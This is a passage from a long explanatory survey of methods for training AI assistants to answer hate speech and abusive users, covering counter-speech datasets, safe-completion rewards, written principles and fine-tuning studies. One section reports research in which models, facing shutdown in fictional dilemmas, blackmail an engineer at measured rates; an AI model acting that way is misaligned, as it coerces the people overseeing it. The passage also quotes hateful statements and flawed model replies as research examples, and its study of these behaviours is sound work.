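Empathetic conversations made three of the four models much easier to misuse. Conversations with disagreeable users made all four harder to misuse, though only slightly for Qwen2.5 and SmolLM3. Cheung and Yang chose low agreeableness after trying ten personality types on Llama 3.1 with the same requests, so the other three models are a fairer test.

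A second experiment separated the effects of the two sides of the conversation. GPT-4o rewrote about 3,000 real chatbot exchanges for use as training data. When it made only the users disagreeable, the trained models became safer but gained little or no warmth. When it also made the assistant's replies warm and de-escalating, the models became both warmer and safer than before training. They also did better than models trained on warmth alone, but only three of the eight comparisons were significant after correction for multiple testing.

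Cheung and Yang argue that in ordinary friendly data, warmth always occurs together with going along with the user, so a model learns them as one habit. Replies to difficult users separate the two, because they have to be kind to someone who can't simply be pleased. Counter-speech shows this distinction more strongly.

The experiment also undercuts the case for human replies. Crowdworkers wrote the empathetic conversations that did so badly, while models wrote the disagreeable ones that did well. The content of the conversations mattered more than who wrote them. The safety scores also slightly overstate how good the replies are. When asked how to torture someone, the model with de-escalating training said it wasn't sure what the user meant and would be happy to help if they explained. The researchers present this as a warm refusal. The reply follows the advice to ask first, but it contains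 no objection to torture, and a crowdworker who never raised one would have done the job badly.

### Whose norms the replies carry

Every reply in ProsocialDialog reflects someone's idea of how people should behave, and the crowdworkers who wrote the replies were mostly American, white and liberal-leaning. This hardly matters for much of the dataset, since few people anywhere would dispute that it's wrong to threaten a classmate. But crowdworkers in Jakarta or Lagos might well write different rules about obeying parents, mocking religion or cutting off a relative, and American conservatives might write different ones about when a joke is bigoted. A model trained on the replies would learn one group's answers to such questions and could present them to everyone as ordinary good manners.

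A hostile user who already thinks that assistants push liberal opinions won't calm down when a reply sounds like the people they are angry with, even if its questions are kind.

Refusals also depend on someone's judgment about which messages deserve one, but that judgment is harder to see. ProsocialDialog's norms are at least written in plain English, so a developer who distrusts them can search the 160,295 rules of thumb and remove or rewrite the contentious ones. The three separate safety labels also preserve some disagreement between workers, but they can't capture disagreement from people who were never asked, so recruiting a wider range of writers is the better remedy.

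Guardrails built on the labels inherit the same norms, but the effect is harder to notice than in a model's replies. A filter that applies a liberal American's sense of what needs caution may block a message before the model replies, which leaves the user with no reply to argue with.

### Shifts in the model's other views

Training on counter-speech might also change how a model answers questions on subjects the replies don't cover. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on sets of 50 to 200 answers about a single subject. The answers were measured in tone, and most of the sets were factually defensible. Yet training on right-leaning answers about economics moved the model rightwards on subjects such as criminal justice and the environment, and left-leaning answers moved it leftwards. The researchers call this ideological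 generalisation. The model seems to infer what kind of person would write such answers and then answer other questions as that person would.

The training set closest to counter-speech had 50 answers to workplace questions about hiring, conflict and policy. They were written in the voice of a consultant who explains individual complaints in terms of wider systems and focuses on the affected employee's perspective. Training on this set moved GPT-4.1's answers on unrelated subjects leftwards by an average of 0.152, on a scale from 0 to 1 scored by another model. This was 90% of the shift caused by training on the openly left-leaning economics answers. The model also endorsed disruptive direct action against fascists.

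Counter-speech could plausibly do the same. Replies that defend minorities against abuse, written largely by liberal Americans, give a model ample evidence to infer a liberal American author. Training an assistant to answer racism could therefore also change its views on taxes.

The evidence for this is limited. Graham and colleagues didn't test counter-speech. Each of their datasets kept to one stance, and the same model wrote all the synthetic answers, whereas ProsocialDialog has many authors and covers many situations. That variety may make a single identity harder to infer, though less so if the writers share a political leaning. The effect was smaller when the answers used an ordinary assistant's tone, and smaller again in Gemma 3, an open model from Google. On an outside benchmark of survey opinions, left-leaning economics training moved GPT-4.1's partisan score only from 0.05 to 0.07.

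Mixing in other data only partly helps. When Graham and colleagues added one general-purpose example for every economics example, the left-trained model kept about half of its shift and still differed significantly from the original in all ten subject areas, while the right-trained model differed significantly in only two. Carefully balancing the data within a topic doesn't reliably prevent a shift either, because even their "balanced" economics answers moved the model somewhat to the right of its starting point.

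Refusals could have a similar effect if they protect some groups and not others, so a developer can't avoid the risk by discarding the counter-speech. Graham and colleagues found that putting five training examples in the original model's prompt usually showed which way fine-tuning would move it. A developer could do the same with five counter-speech dialogues and then ask the model about crime, taxes and the environment. Any shift would be a warning. Even if nothing shifted, the developer would need to ask the same questions again after training, because fine-tuning sometimes moved the model on subjects where the prompt had not.

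## The case for written principles and model-generated replies

Chatbots can write counter-speech on request, such as a rebuttal of the claim that Muslims refuse to work. In *Counterspeech for Mitigating the Influence of Media Bias*, Lin, Feng and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 offensive comments from Twitter and asked it for counter-speech, without providing examples or extra training. Human evaluators judged that fewer than 5% of its replies weren't counter-speech.

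Supporters of the third view conclude that models need guidance on when to argue with a bigot, how firmly and for what purpose, rather than thousands more dialogues showing them how. Developers can write that guidance down, and models can then generate example replies and judge them against it. If the developers later decide that an assistant should ask a question before it rebuts anything, they can change a paragraph and generate the replies again, whereas with ProsocialDialog they would have to rehire the crowdworkers.

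### Judging the reply instead of the prompt

OpenAI trained GPT-5 partly in this way. Its earlier models learned to sort prompts into those they should answer and those they should refuse, and *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily a prompt's wording could change that decision. One of those models, o3, answered in full when a prompt asked in technical language for the electrical details of igniting a firework compound from a distance, but refused when a prompt asking for the same details began "Tell me how to light".

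Safe-completion training judges whether the reply is safe. Each sensitive prompt belongs to a category, and people write a policy for each category on what a reply may contain. In the first stage, a reasoning model reads the prompt and the policy, reasons about both and answers, and a second model discards unsafe answers. OpenAI then fine-tunes the new model on the prompt, the reasoning and the answer but leaves out the policy, so the model has to learn to apply it without seeing it. The answer can be direct help, partial help that stays general, or a courteous refusal with a reason and an alternative.

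The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out replies and training reinforces the ones that earn a high reward. Two other models score each reply from 0 to 1, one for helpfulness (*h*) and one for safety (*s*), and the reward is their product:

r = h · s

A reply counts as helpful if it does what the user asked, or if it explains a refusal well and offers a useful alternative. Suppose a user asks for a racist joke. With invented scores, the rewards might look like this:

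| Reply | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A racist joke | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| A milder racist joke | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.28 |
| "I can't help with that." | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| A refusal that gives a reason and offers another joke | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |

OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a shorter account of the method, points out that a model can be safe by refusing everything, but such a model would get little reward here. In the example, however, the milder racist joke gets a higher reward than the curt refusal unless the safety model scores the joke below about 0.14, so a lenient safety model could teach the assistant to compromise with bigots.

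Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a smaller model, one to refuse and one to give safe completions, with no other differences between them. They tested both on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The two were about equally safe on openly malicious prompts overall, but the safe-completion version was safer on the hateful ones. Its safe replies to malicious prompts also scored over a point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4.

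Part of that last gain comes from the scale, on which a flat refusal scores 1 and a reply with some safety education scores 2. A model can therefore gain a point by adding a sentence about why racist jokes do harm, whether or not the user wants to hear it. Human reviewers also found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other version more helpful in 30%, but they saw only prompts about illegal activity.

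The method doesn't settle how to answer someone who asserts that Muslims refuse to work but makes no request. A reply that agreed would presumably break the policy on hate. A rebuttal, a question and a polite change of subject could all be safe, so the choice between them depends on what the helpfulness model has learned to reward. Under the policy on illegal activity, if a user announces that they mean to do harm, such as blowing up a building, the model should disengage and refuse courteously, even if the information they want is otherwise allowed. If OpenAI treats violent extremists the same way, an assistant could offer counter-speech to casual bigots but withhold it from the people with the most dangerous views. The four categories of prompt in the test don't include abuse of the assistant.

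### Anthropic's constitution

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses in training, covers much more than safety. It describes the values and character the company wants Claude to have. Anthropic generally favours "good values and judgment over strict rules" and tries to explain the rules it keeps. It wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to work out such rules for itself, and to act well where no rule fits.

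Anthropic writes in its short guidance on hostility towards Claude that it wants Claude to feel free to set boundaries openly in cases of insult, malice or sustained abuse. Claude may do this but doesn't have to, so a Claude model that ignores a user's swearing and corrects their spreadsheet formula is also following the constitution. A rule such as "warn the user after three insults" would be easier to test, but it would treat someone who insults the model after losing an afternoon's work the same as someone who does it for fun.

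Claude's permission to set boundaries is less useful when the user attacks a group outside the conversation, because the user isn't mistreating Claude. Claude then has to reason from broader values such as care for the people involved, and two sensible readers of the constitution could disagree about whether that means rebutting the user or asking a question first. When Anthropic published the constitution, it also acknowledged that Claude's outputs might not always live up to it.

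### Which training carried over to new situations

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested whether models act on principles like these, using fictional dilemmas unrelated to hate speech. In one, a model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down, and it has the chance to blackmail him. The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of model-written data and measured how often it misbehaved across three such tests.

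| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with an assistant that behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with an assistant that also reasons about its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same kind of data, but more of it | about 85 million | 1% |
| Conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the assistant gives advice | 3 million | about 1% |

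Training the model on examples of good behaviour without good reasons improved its behaviour surprisingly little, even though the dilemmas in the examples closely resembled the test. The advice conversations worked as well as the largest set of these dilemmas, using about a twenty-eighth as much data. Their benefits also carried over better to separate automated audits, where training on test-like dilemmas didn't reduce misbehaviour. The model trained on advice had the best overall score in an audit of that kind.

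To make the advice data, Claude invented a user with a difficult problem, such as arbitrating a copyright dispute over AI-generated content, and drafted a reply. It then reread the conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the reply to fit. When the researchers skipped the rewrite, misbehaviour rose to 19%, so nearly all the benefit depended on checking the reply against written principles.

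Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. A large enough set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning. About 12,000 of the stories showed AI characters setting healthy boundaries and staying calm in hard conversations, and many involved only a difficult user. Adding these stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. They didn't test whether the same stories improve replies to abuse, though it would be natural to expect so.

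Their results are stronger evidence for giving reasons than for having models write the replies, since they didn't compare model-written with human-written data. ProsocialDialog already attaches a rule of thumb to its human-written replies. A developer could check those replies against a set of principles and add the reasoning.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, offer another reason to combine the two. They trained models on documents about a written specification of how the model should behave, then gave them identical fine-tuning. Models trained on documents about different specifications could end up with different values. This suggests that the same counter-speech dialogues might teach one model to defend people under attack and another to win arguments, depending on the documents each was trained on beforehand.

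Other evidence is less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that a model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs scored much the same on realistic chat and agent tests as one trained on documents about badly behaved AIs. Any harm from the documents about bad behaviour tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. The researchers call their results early, and they used a different model and different documents from Anthropic's, but the results show that reading about good behaviour isn't always enough.

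Anthropic's own staff have doubts too. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, from seven months earlier, because Kutasov and colleagues chose a few methods after trying many, and found that the effects of only some training data carried over to new contexts. So a developer can't assume that a model will apply a principle with every hostile user. A model that calmly sets a boundary when someone insults it in a chat might grovel when the same person swears at it halfway through a long coding task. Developers need to test each case separately.

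### Replies built from psychological principles

The principles can also come from psychology. In *PSYCHOSAFE*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of 8,019 harmful prompts and refusals around methods that people use in crises, such as motivational interviewing, in which a counsellor helps someone find their own reasons to change. They collected 54,109 prompts from 16 existing safety datasets and kept those that fitted one of five areas: suicide and self-harm, sexual crimes, substance use, weapons, and violence. They considered hate and harassment but left them out. They judged that brief interventions for hate exist, but excluded it because it isn't a clinical condition and they were unsure whether it involves acute risk.

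The researchers wrote 14 replies by hand to cover all 8,019 prompts. They based each reply on one psychological method, and an expert in psychology reviewed them. Every reply contains a supportive refusal, a suggested calming or self-help step, a referral to outside help such as a helpline, and closing encouragement. A language model then wrote the reasoning that leads from each prompt to its reply.

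Barmina and colleagues tried two ways of using this material with Qwen3.5, an open model. In the first, they fine-tuned the model on the dataset. In the second, they put the principles in its instructions, along with two sample replies for each area, and let it write its own replies. A larger model scored the results on 500 new prompts.

| Version | Refused | Use of psychology (1–5) | Pointed to outside help | Relevance (1–5) |
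|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 90.6% | 3.38 | 64.8% | 3.90 |
| PsychoSafe instructions | 96.0% | 4.56 | 95.2% | 4.52 |
| Fine-tuned, ordinary instructions | 100% | 3.86 | 99.8% | 3.37 |

The instructions raised the overall score by 28%. Part of that gain was inevitable, because the instructions included providing helplines and psychological methods, which earned points in the scoring. The gain in relevance is more impressive.

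Fine-tuning made the replies less relevant. The model often gave a generic crisis reply, treated factual questions as emergencies and sometimes mistook a victim for a perpetrator. Each of the 14 replies covered nearly 600 prompts on average, so they were as generic as stock refusals, even though people wrote them. The comparison therefore favours stated principles over a handful of human templates, but it is much weaker evidence of how principles would compare with 8,019 individually written human replies.

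It is also unclear how well the fine-tuning works outside the five areas it covered. On SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests in 44 categories, the fine-tuned model complied with none, while the original complied with 17.1%. On XSTest, however, the fine-tuned model refused only 17% of unsafe prompts, while the original refused 59%. Barmina and colleagues take the XSTest result as a sign that the training works poorly outside its five areas. But SORRY-Bench also covers many topics outside them, so the two results are hard to reconcile. Different models scored the two tests, which may partly explain the conflict.

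A study of how models reply to people in distress supports the idea that models need to know how to respond as well as recognise the kind of message. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models social media posts by people who mentioned suicide or self-harm. Sometimes they added labels describing what the post expressed, sometimes a response protocol written with clinicians, and sometimes both. On one set of Reddit posts, labels alone cut Llama 3.1's refusal rate from 12.9% to 1.2%, but raised the share of its replies with at least one risky feature, such as false information, from 55.5% to 71.8%. The protocol alone reduced risky replies in 22 of 24 comparisons, and reduced refusals in the models that refused most.

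When the researchers removed the internal direction behind refusals from two of the models, refusals nearly vanished, but risky replies became more common in five of six comparisons. Hostile users need different treatment from people in despair, but developers could plausibly make the same mistake with both. A developer who only adds a hate classifier, or only stops the model from refusing, may get an assistant that engages badly with bigots.

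### How human and model replies differ

Lin and colleagues compared model replies with human ones. Their dataset has 853 offensive Twitter comments on news stories, each with a human reply. They asked GPT-4 to answer the same comments and had evaluators sort the replies by strategy.

| Strategy | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing out hypocrisy or contradiction | 18.1% | 16.1% |
| Humour and sarcasm | 16.8% | 8.6% |
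| Hostile language | 16.0% | 6.9% |
| Positive tone | 12.9% | 20.2% |
| Denouncing | 10.0% | 12.6% |
| Presenting facts | 10.0% | 13.7% |
| Asking a question back | 8.9% | 3.3% |
| Warning of consequences | 3.5% | 7.9% |
| Expressing affiliation | 3.0% | 3.1% |

Annotators often disagreed about which strategy a human reply used, so small differences between the human and GPT-4 replies mean little. The large differences are what most people would expect. GPT-4's replies were friendlier and less abusive, but also less funny and less curious. They averaged 46 words to the human replies' 19. They were also much more alike, scoring 0.62 for diversity of meaning, compared with 0.90 for the human replies.

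The shortage of questions matters because Kim and colleagues taught their crowdworkers to open by asking one. A developer can request more questions with one sentence of instruction, but the sameness of the replies is harder to fix. One comment claimed that China and Ukraine own Joe Biden's family. The model's reply began "I appreciate your passion for politics" and recommended finding common ground, without addressing the claim. That reply would have suited almost any angry comment about politics, and a user who has received several like it will probably stop reading them. People may also give less weight to a chatbot's politeness because they know that, unlike a stranger who stays calm when insulted, it has made no effort.

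Lin and colleagues' evaluators, by contrast, were asked to imagine that they had written the offensive comment, and 77.4% said GPT-4's reply would convince them more easily than the human one. This supports model-written replies, but only to a limited extent. The evaluators weren't angry, and since they judged replies one comment at a time, they had little chance to tire of the style. The human replies were ones that Twitter users had happened to post, and about one in six was hostile. GPT-4 therefore outperformed typical users, which is easier than outperforming people who are good at answering hostile comments.

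Human examples made GPT-4's replies more varied without any training. When the researchers named a strategy and showed the model a few human replies that used it, its diversity score rose from 0.62 to 0.78. But its score on an automated measure of whether the replies were counter-speech fell from 0.79 to 0.61, so some of the variety may have come from replies that strayed from the task or copied people's bad habits. Variety also matters if developers train on the replies, since thousands of rebuttals in one polite voice could increase the chance of a political shift like the one Graham and colleagues found.

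Supporters of the third view can accept all this and still use human dialogues only for testing, not training. Lin and colleagues used theirs for testing, scoring model replies partly on how closely they resembled the human ones. Resemblance was a poor guide to quality. Model replies were most like the human ones when the researchers asked for hostile language. Adding the news headline made the GPT models' replies less like the human ones but better as counter-arguments, according to an automated score.

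A better test would show judges a model's reply beside one from a skilled human counter-speaker, without saying which is which, and continue for enough turns that repetition could become annoying. The test would be less informative if the model had been trained on the same dialogues, since it might have memorised them. Kutasov and colleagues likewise valued their blackmail tests because they were unlike anything in the training data. Public arguments may already be in a model's pretraining data, so the test would ideally use human dialogues that nobody has posted online.

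## Counter-speech datasets and the models trained on them

Human counter-speech that doesn't come from online posts is rare, because people have to write it specifically for a dataset. Several research groups have organised such writing since 2019. Their datasets fit the definition of counter-speech better than ProsocialDialog does, because they focus on hateful messages and leave out everyday misconduct such as cheating in exams.

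Qian and colleagues published an early counter-speech dataset in 2019, in which crowdworkers answered hateful posts from Reddit and from Gab, a lightly moderated social network. CONAN, from the same year, contains replies to anti-Muslim messages, written by staff of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that counter online hate. Its successors, Multi-target CONAN and DIALOCONAN, cover more groups, and language models drafted much of their text. Saha and colleagues used crowdworkers, as Qian's team had, to build *CROWDCOUNTER*. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Robustness for Abuse Mitigation with Counterspeech* (Chung and Bright, 2024) describes DynaCounter, a dataset from the Alan Turing Institute in London. Chung and Bright asked staff of a civil society organisation to write replies that would fool a classifier.

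The counts for the four older datasets below come from *Machines Against Rage*, a doctoral thesis by Bonaldi (2025), who helped build the two later CONAN sets.

| Dataset | Source of the hate | Who wrote the replies | Size | Languages | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues, 2019 | Reddit and Gab posts | Crowdworkers | 29,388 replies | English | Single replies |
| CONAN, 2019 | NGO staff | NGO staff, plus paraphrases by non-experts | 14,988 pairs | English, French, Italian | Single replies |
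| Multi-target CONAN, 2021 | NGO staff and a model | NGO staff and a model, with human corrections | 5,003 pairs | English | Single replies |
| DIALOCONAN, 2022 | NGO staff and models | NGO staff and models, with human corrections | 3,059 dialogues (16,625 turns) | English | Dialogues, mostly of 4 to 8 turns |
| *CROWDCOUNTER*, 2024 | Gab posts | Crowdworkers | 3,425 pairs | English | Single replies |
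| DynaCounter, 2024 | A model | Civil society staff | 1,911 replies, of which 1,576 are counter-speech | English | Single replies |

### What each way of collecting gains and loses

None of the six takes its replies from real arguments, although scraping social media is the most common way to collect counter-speech. Scraping gives a lot of varied, natural language, but much of it isn't counter-speech. For comparison with DynaCounter, Chung and Bright collected 6,956 replies to abusive tweets about footballers in England. Of these, 62% disagreed with the abuse, 34% agreed with it, and only 7% supported the player. A model trained on the unfiltered replies would often join in the abuse. Scraped replies also raise privacy problems, and Chung and Bright couldn't release theirs. As Bonaldi points out, anyone can search for the text of a published reply and find the account that posted it, which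 is dangerous for NGO staff who work undercover.

Crowdworkers can produce thousands of replies that follow instructions, but the replies tend to be simple. One in the dataset by Qian and colleagues reads, "Stop using racist and medical conditions as an insult." It fairly objects to the vocabulary but doesn't address the point. Saha and colleagues tried to get better replies from crowdworkers by selecting them and checking their work. Of 194 people who took a trial, 91 passed and 44 wrote replies. The website rejected any reply that had five words or fewer, failed a grammar check or nearly repeated one that others had already submitted many times. The resulting replies averaged 20.7 words and scored 0.85 for diversity of meaning, compared with about 16 words and about 0.73 in the older dataset. The checks evidently let through the reworked templates that make many of the warnings so alike,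 since a reply can repeat an idea in different words.

Experts write better replies, which can show users where a belief came from. In one that Bonaldi quotes, an expert answers the claim that Jews control the banks and Hollywood by tracing it to *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a forgery from the late 19th century, and to older accusations that Jews spread the plague. But expert replies are slow and expensive to produce. CONAN covers only one target group, and a later set of expert replies has just 195 pairs.

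Multi-target CONAN was an attempt to produce more counter-speech of expert quality. Twenty people from two NGOs first wrote 880 pairs of hateful messages and replies. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on these pairs and had it generate both the messages and the replies for new ones. Three trained interns then approved, corrected or discarded each pair and checked any facts. After every 500 accepted pairs, the researchers retrained the model on all the pairs collected so far.

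A typical correction shows why the interns were needed. In answer to a claim that transgender people want to rape children, GPT-2 wrote that transgender people might be worried about a rise in hate crimes, which it then described as "down to 28 percent". This draft looked like a factual rebuttal, but its figure undermined its argument. The corrected reply tells the speaker to worry instead about hate crimes against queer people, with the claim that these have almost doubled since 2014.

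The interns had to correct less with each round, but the material became more repetitive and some target groups started to disappear. The pairs they accepted unchanged often contained stock phrases such as "You cannot say this about an entire religion". The researchers then gave the model outside material, such as hateful statements from another dataset and arguments from a debating website. This made the pairs more varied, but the interns had to correct more. The debates could not replace the NGO examples, however. A version of GPT-2 trained only on the debates gave a reply that was valid as a counter-argument but appalling as counter-speech. It answered a call to kill all Jews by saying that there were "many alternatives to removing jews", such as converting them to Buddhism.

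Of the six datasets, only DIALOCONAN includes counter-speech beyond the first reply. Two NGO workers with more than ten years' experience wrote 222 dialogues between a hateful speaker and an NGO worker. The researchers made most of the rest by joining pairs from Multi-target CONAN, paraphrasing the replies in existing dialogues, or having models generate whole dialogues. The joined dialogues needed the least correction. Reviewers deleted 12% of their turns, compared with 41% of the turns in generated dialogues.

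When two message-reply pairs in DIALOCONAN didn't fit together, the interns reviewing the dialogues were advised to edit the next hateful message so that it followed from the previous reply. This editing makes the hateful speaker seem to listen and respond, so the dataset can't show which replies calm a real person. ProsocialDialog has the same limitation because GPT-3 wrote its objectionable lines.

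Ten members of the civil society organisation wrote the replies in DynaCounter to trick a classifier that judged whether a reply disagreed with an abusive message. They spent an hour on this in each of four rounds, and after each round Chung and Bright retrained the classifier on the new examples. Emojis and hashtags worked best, fooling it 47% of the time. One reply begins, "I'm vegan, I don't shoot anything with a face", and goes on in slang to ask for love and respect. Examples like this are useful for testing a hate classifier or a counter-speech detector. They are poor examples for an assistant to imitate, because replies written to confuse a classifier would also confuse people.

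### A small stock of much-used data

Counter-speech researchers often reuse the same few datasets. *Can NLP Tackle Hate Speech in the Real World?* (Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 74 computing studies of counter-speech. Close to half reused existing data, and 66% of those used some version of CONAN. Because the datasets are public, newer models may have been pretrained on them. A high score on Multi-target CONAN might therefore reflect memorized answers, although Dinkar and colleagues call this speculative.

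Heavy reuse of a dataset also spreads one group's habits. Poudhar, Konstas and Abercrombie (2024), in *A Strategy Labelled Dataset of Counterspeech*, sorted 1,000 replies from Multi-target CONAN by strategy and found that correcting facts was the most common. Saha and colleagues' list of types has no category for correcting facts. A model trained on Multi-target CONAN would therefore learn to correct people, while a model trained on Saha and colleagues' data would learn to warn, question or shame them. Neither dataset provides evidence for its approach, because neither records what happened to the people who received the replies.

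### Plain fine-tuning

The simplest way to use a dataset is to fine-tune a model to predict each reply from the hateful message before it, with the loss described earlier. Bonaldi reports an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned five small models this way on 4,003 pairs from Multi-target CONAN, keeping 500 pairs for adjusting the training and another 500 for testing. Each model wrote several replies to every test message, and a program picked the one closest to the human reply. Two trained annotators then rated the chosen replies to 200 messages.

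BART scored highest of the models for suitability, at 3.79 out of 5, but only 2.55 for how specifically its replies answered the message. GPT-2 scored 3.56 for suitability and 2.88 for specificity. The method of choosing words made a similar difference. Beam search, which looks for the most probable reply overall, scored 3.94 for suitability and 2.50 for specificity, while picking at random from the 40 most probable next words scored 3.16 and 2.72. The replies rated most suitable were also the least specific, and they repeated one another about twice as much as the others.

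An assistant will encounter hatred of groups that its training data doesn't cover, so the researchers also trained models with one group left out at a time. The models did worse on the missing group, and training carried over best between similar groups. Data about Jews seemed to help most with hatred of Muslims, and data about LGBT+ people seemed to help most with hatred of women. This suggests that covering a wide range of groups improves a dataset more than adding many more replies about one group.

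All these models are tiny by today's standards. GPT-4 could already write counter-speech without such training, so the better question for a developer is whether the training improves a capable model at all.

### CoARL

Hateful remarks often leave the hateful part unsaid. "Always quiet before the headscarves show up" contains no slur and makes no explicit claim about Muslims. Anyone replying has to work out that the speaker is accusing them of disturbing the peace. *Intent-conditioned and Non-toxic Counterspeech Generation using Multi-Task Instruction Tuning with RLAIF* (Hengle, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) describes CoARL, a three-phase method that teaches a model to infer such implied meanings before teaching it to write counter-speech.

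1. The model, Google's FLAN-T5, learns to explain offensive statements in seven ways, including whom they target, what the speaker intends and how the targets might feel.
2. It learns to write a reply of a requested type: positive, informative, questioning or denouncing. The examples come from a new dataset of 13,952 replies to 3,488 hateful statements. To protect what the model learned in the first phase, the researchers freeze its weights and train only a small add-on called an adapter. For a weight matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, an adapter of rank 16 has 32,000 numbers to train instead of a million.
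3. In reinforcement learning, three other models score the model's replies, and a penalty discourages it from drifting too far from the second phase.

The reward in the third phase is an average:

r = ⅓ · [(1 − PC)/2 + AQ + (1 − T)]

PC is a stance score from −1 (the reply opposes the hateful statement) to 1 (the reply supports it). AQ is argument quality and T is toxicity, both from 0 to 1. In the final test, CoARL's replies averaged −0.130 for stance, 0.824 for quality and 0.067 for toxicity. Putting these into the formula gives (0.565 + 0.824 + 0.933)/3, or about 0.77, compared with 0.76 for the model without reinforcement learning. Most of that small gain came from the drop in toxicity from 0.101 to 0.067. Leaving out the explanation phase raised toxicity to 0.124 but lowered argument quality only to 0.816, so learning the implied meaning seems to have improved the arguments only slightly.

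GPT-4, given only a few examples in its prompt, also scores 0.76 by this calculation. Hengle and colleagues then asked 35 people with a background in language technology or social science to compare the models' replies. The table shows how often they preferred CoARL's replies.

| Quality judged | Against GPT-4 | Against GPT-3.5 | Against fine-tuned DialoGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes sense without further context | 57% | 60% | 62% |
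| Grammar and fluency | 32% | 31% | 47% |
| Relevance to the hateful statement | 39% | 55% | 73% |
| Convincing argument | 46% | 38% | 58% |
| Matches the requested type | 61% | 68% | 66% |

CoARL followed instructions about the type of reply well, and it beat an older model trained on the same kind of data in most respects. But people found GPT-4's replies more relevant and more convincing than CoARL's. By contrast, the automatic stance scorer rated GPT-4's replies as slightly supportive of the hateful statements on average, which is hard to believe. The scorer may have counted a polite tone as agreement, in which case a model trained to raise its score could learn to sound more opposed without arguing any better.

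### Preferences and outcomes

CoARL needs a scorer that gives each reply a number. Preference training can instead start from comparisons between replies, which are easier for people to make. A common version uses the contrastive loss described in the discussion of ProsocialDialog, with one unsuitable reply for each suitable one.

Multi-target CONAN has material for such comparisons, because it keeps many of GPT-2's original drafts alongside the corrected versions. Bonaldi's group instead used these pairs to train a second model to correct the first one's drafts. Two expert annotators compared drafts with automatic corrections. For new replies from the best model, they preferred the correction in 37% of cases and the draft in 19%, and had no preference in the rest. A model can therefore learn something reusable from people's corrections, though they would help less with facts. By comparing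 the two replies about hate crimes, a model can learn that "almost doubled" is better than "down to 28 percent" in that case, but not how to look up the figure for the next case.

Both methods reward replies that look good to a judge. *Beating Hateful Narratives on Social Media with Facts* (Damo, Cabrio and Villata, 2025) summarises a different approach by Hong and colleagues (2024), who steered a model towards replies expected to lead to a less uncivil conversation, or to the hateful speaker coming back without more hate. Of these methods, this comes closest to training for de-escalation. A friendly question that calmed the speaker would count as a success, even if an expert in argument thought it weak.

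A developer can't post every candidate reply and wait to see what happens, so the training needs a prediction of how the conversation would continue. A prediction based on past conversations can overstate the effect of kind replies, because people probably give them more often to speakers who seem reasonable and who would have calmed down more often anyway. A calm outcome also doesn't mean that anyone challenged the hateful claim. Replying "They sure do" to someone who says women belong in the home might end the argument peacefully, but it agrees with the claim.

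### Replies that would fit any message

Models trained on counter-speech often produce plausible replies with almost no content. One message in Bonaldi's thesis complains that migrants can become citizens after five years even if they have no valid residence permit or are criminals, and that this destroys the welfare state. A fine-tuned GPT-2 answered, "I don't understand why you think this way about migrants", and added that they only want a better life. The same reply would fit any complaint about migrants. Another model kept calling people "our brothers and sisters", whichever group was under attack.

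Bonaldi suspected that the models were giving too much weight to a few words. Attention determines how much each earlier word affects what a model does next, and its weights add up to 1. When GPT-2 wrote counter-speech, words that name a group or belong to a stereotype about it, such as "migrants" and "steal", received an average weight of 0.013, compared with 0.008 for other words. Replies written with more evenly spread attention tended to be more specific, with a correlation of 0.42. This doesn't prove that narrow attention causes vagueness, but it gave the researchers an idea to test.

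They tested two changes to the training loss. The first, EAR, rewards the model for spreading its attention:

L = (ordinary loss) − α · (average entropy of the attention weights)

Entropy is highest when every word gets the same weight, and α sets how strongly entropy counts. The second change, KLAR, sets a target weight for each word and penalises the model for departing from it. For "Migrants steal our jobs" followed by the first two words of a reply, the target might be 0.6 for "Migrants" and 0.08 for each of the other five words.

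The table shows annotators' ratings, from 1 to 5, of how specific the replies were. Contrastive search and beam search are ways of choosing words.

| Test | Ordinary training | KLAR | EAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar groups, contrastive search | 2.62 | 2.47 | 2.45 |
| Familiar groups, beam search | 2.60 | 2.52 | 2.62 |
| Groups left out of training, contrastive search | 2.18 | 2.25 | 2.26 |
| Groups left out of training, beam search | 2.10 | 2.13 | 2.29 |

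For groups the model had trained on, the changes made no useful difference to specificity or made it worse. For groups it hadn't trained on, they raised specificity by at most 0.19 points, and every score stayed below the middle of the scale. Bonaldi's example of an improved reply to the complaint about citizenship cites the European Convention on Human Rights. It is more informative than "I don't understand why you think this way", but it doesn't address whether the complaint is true.

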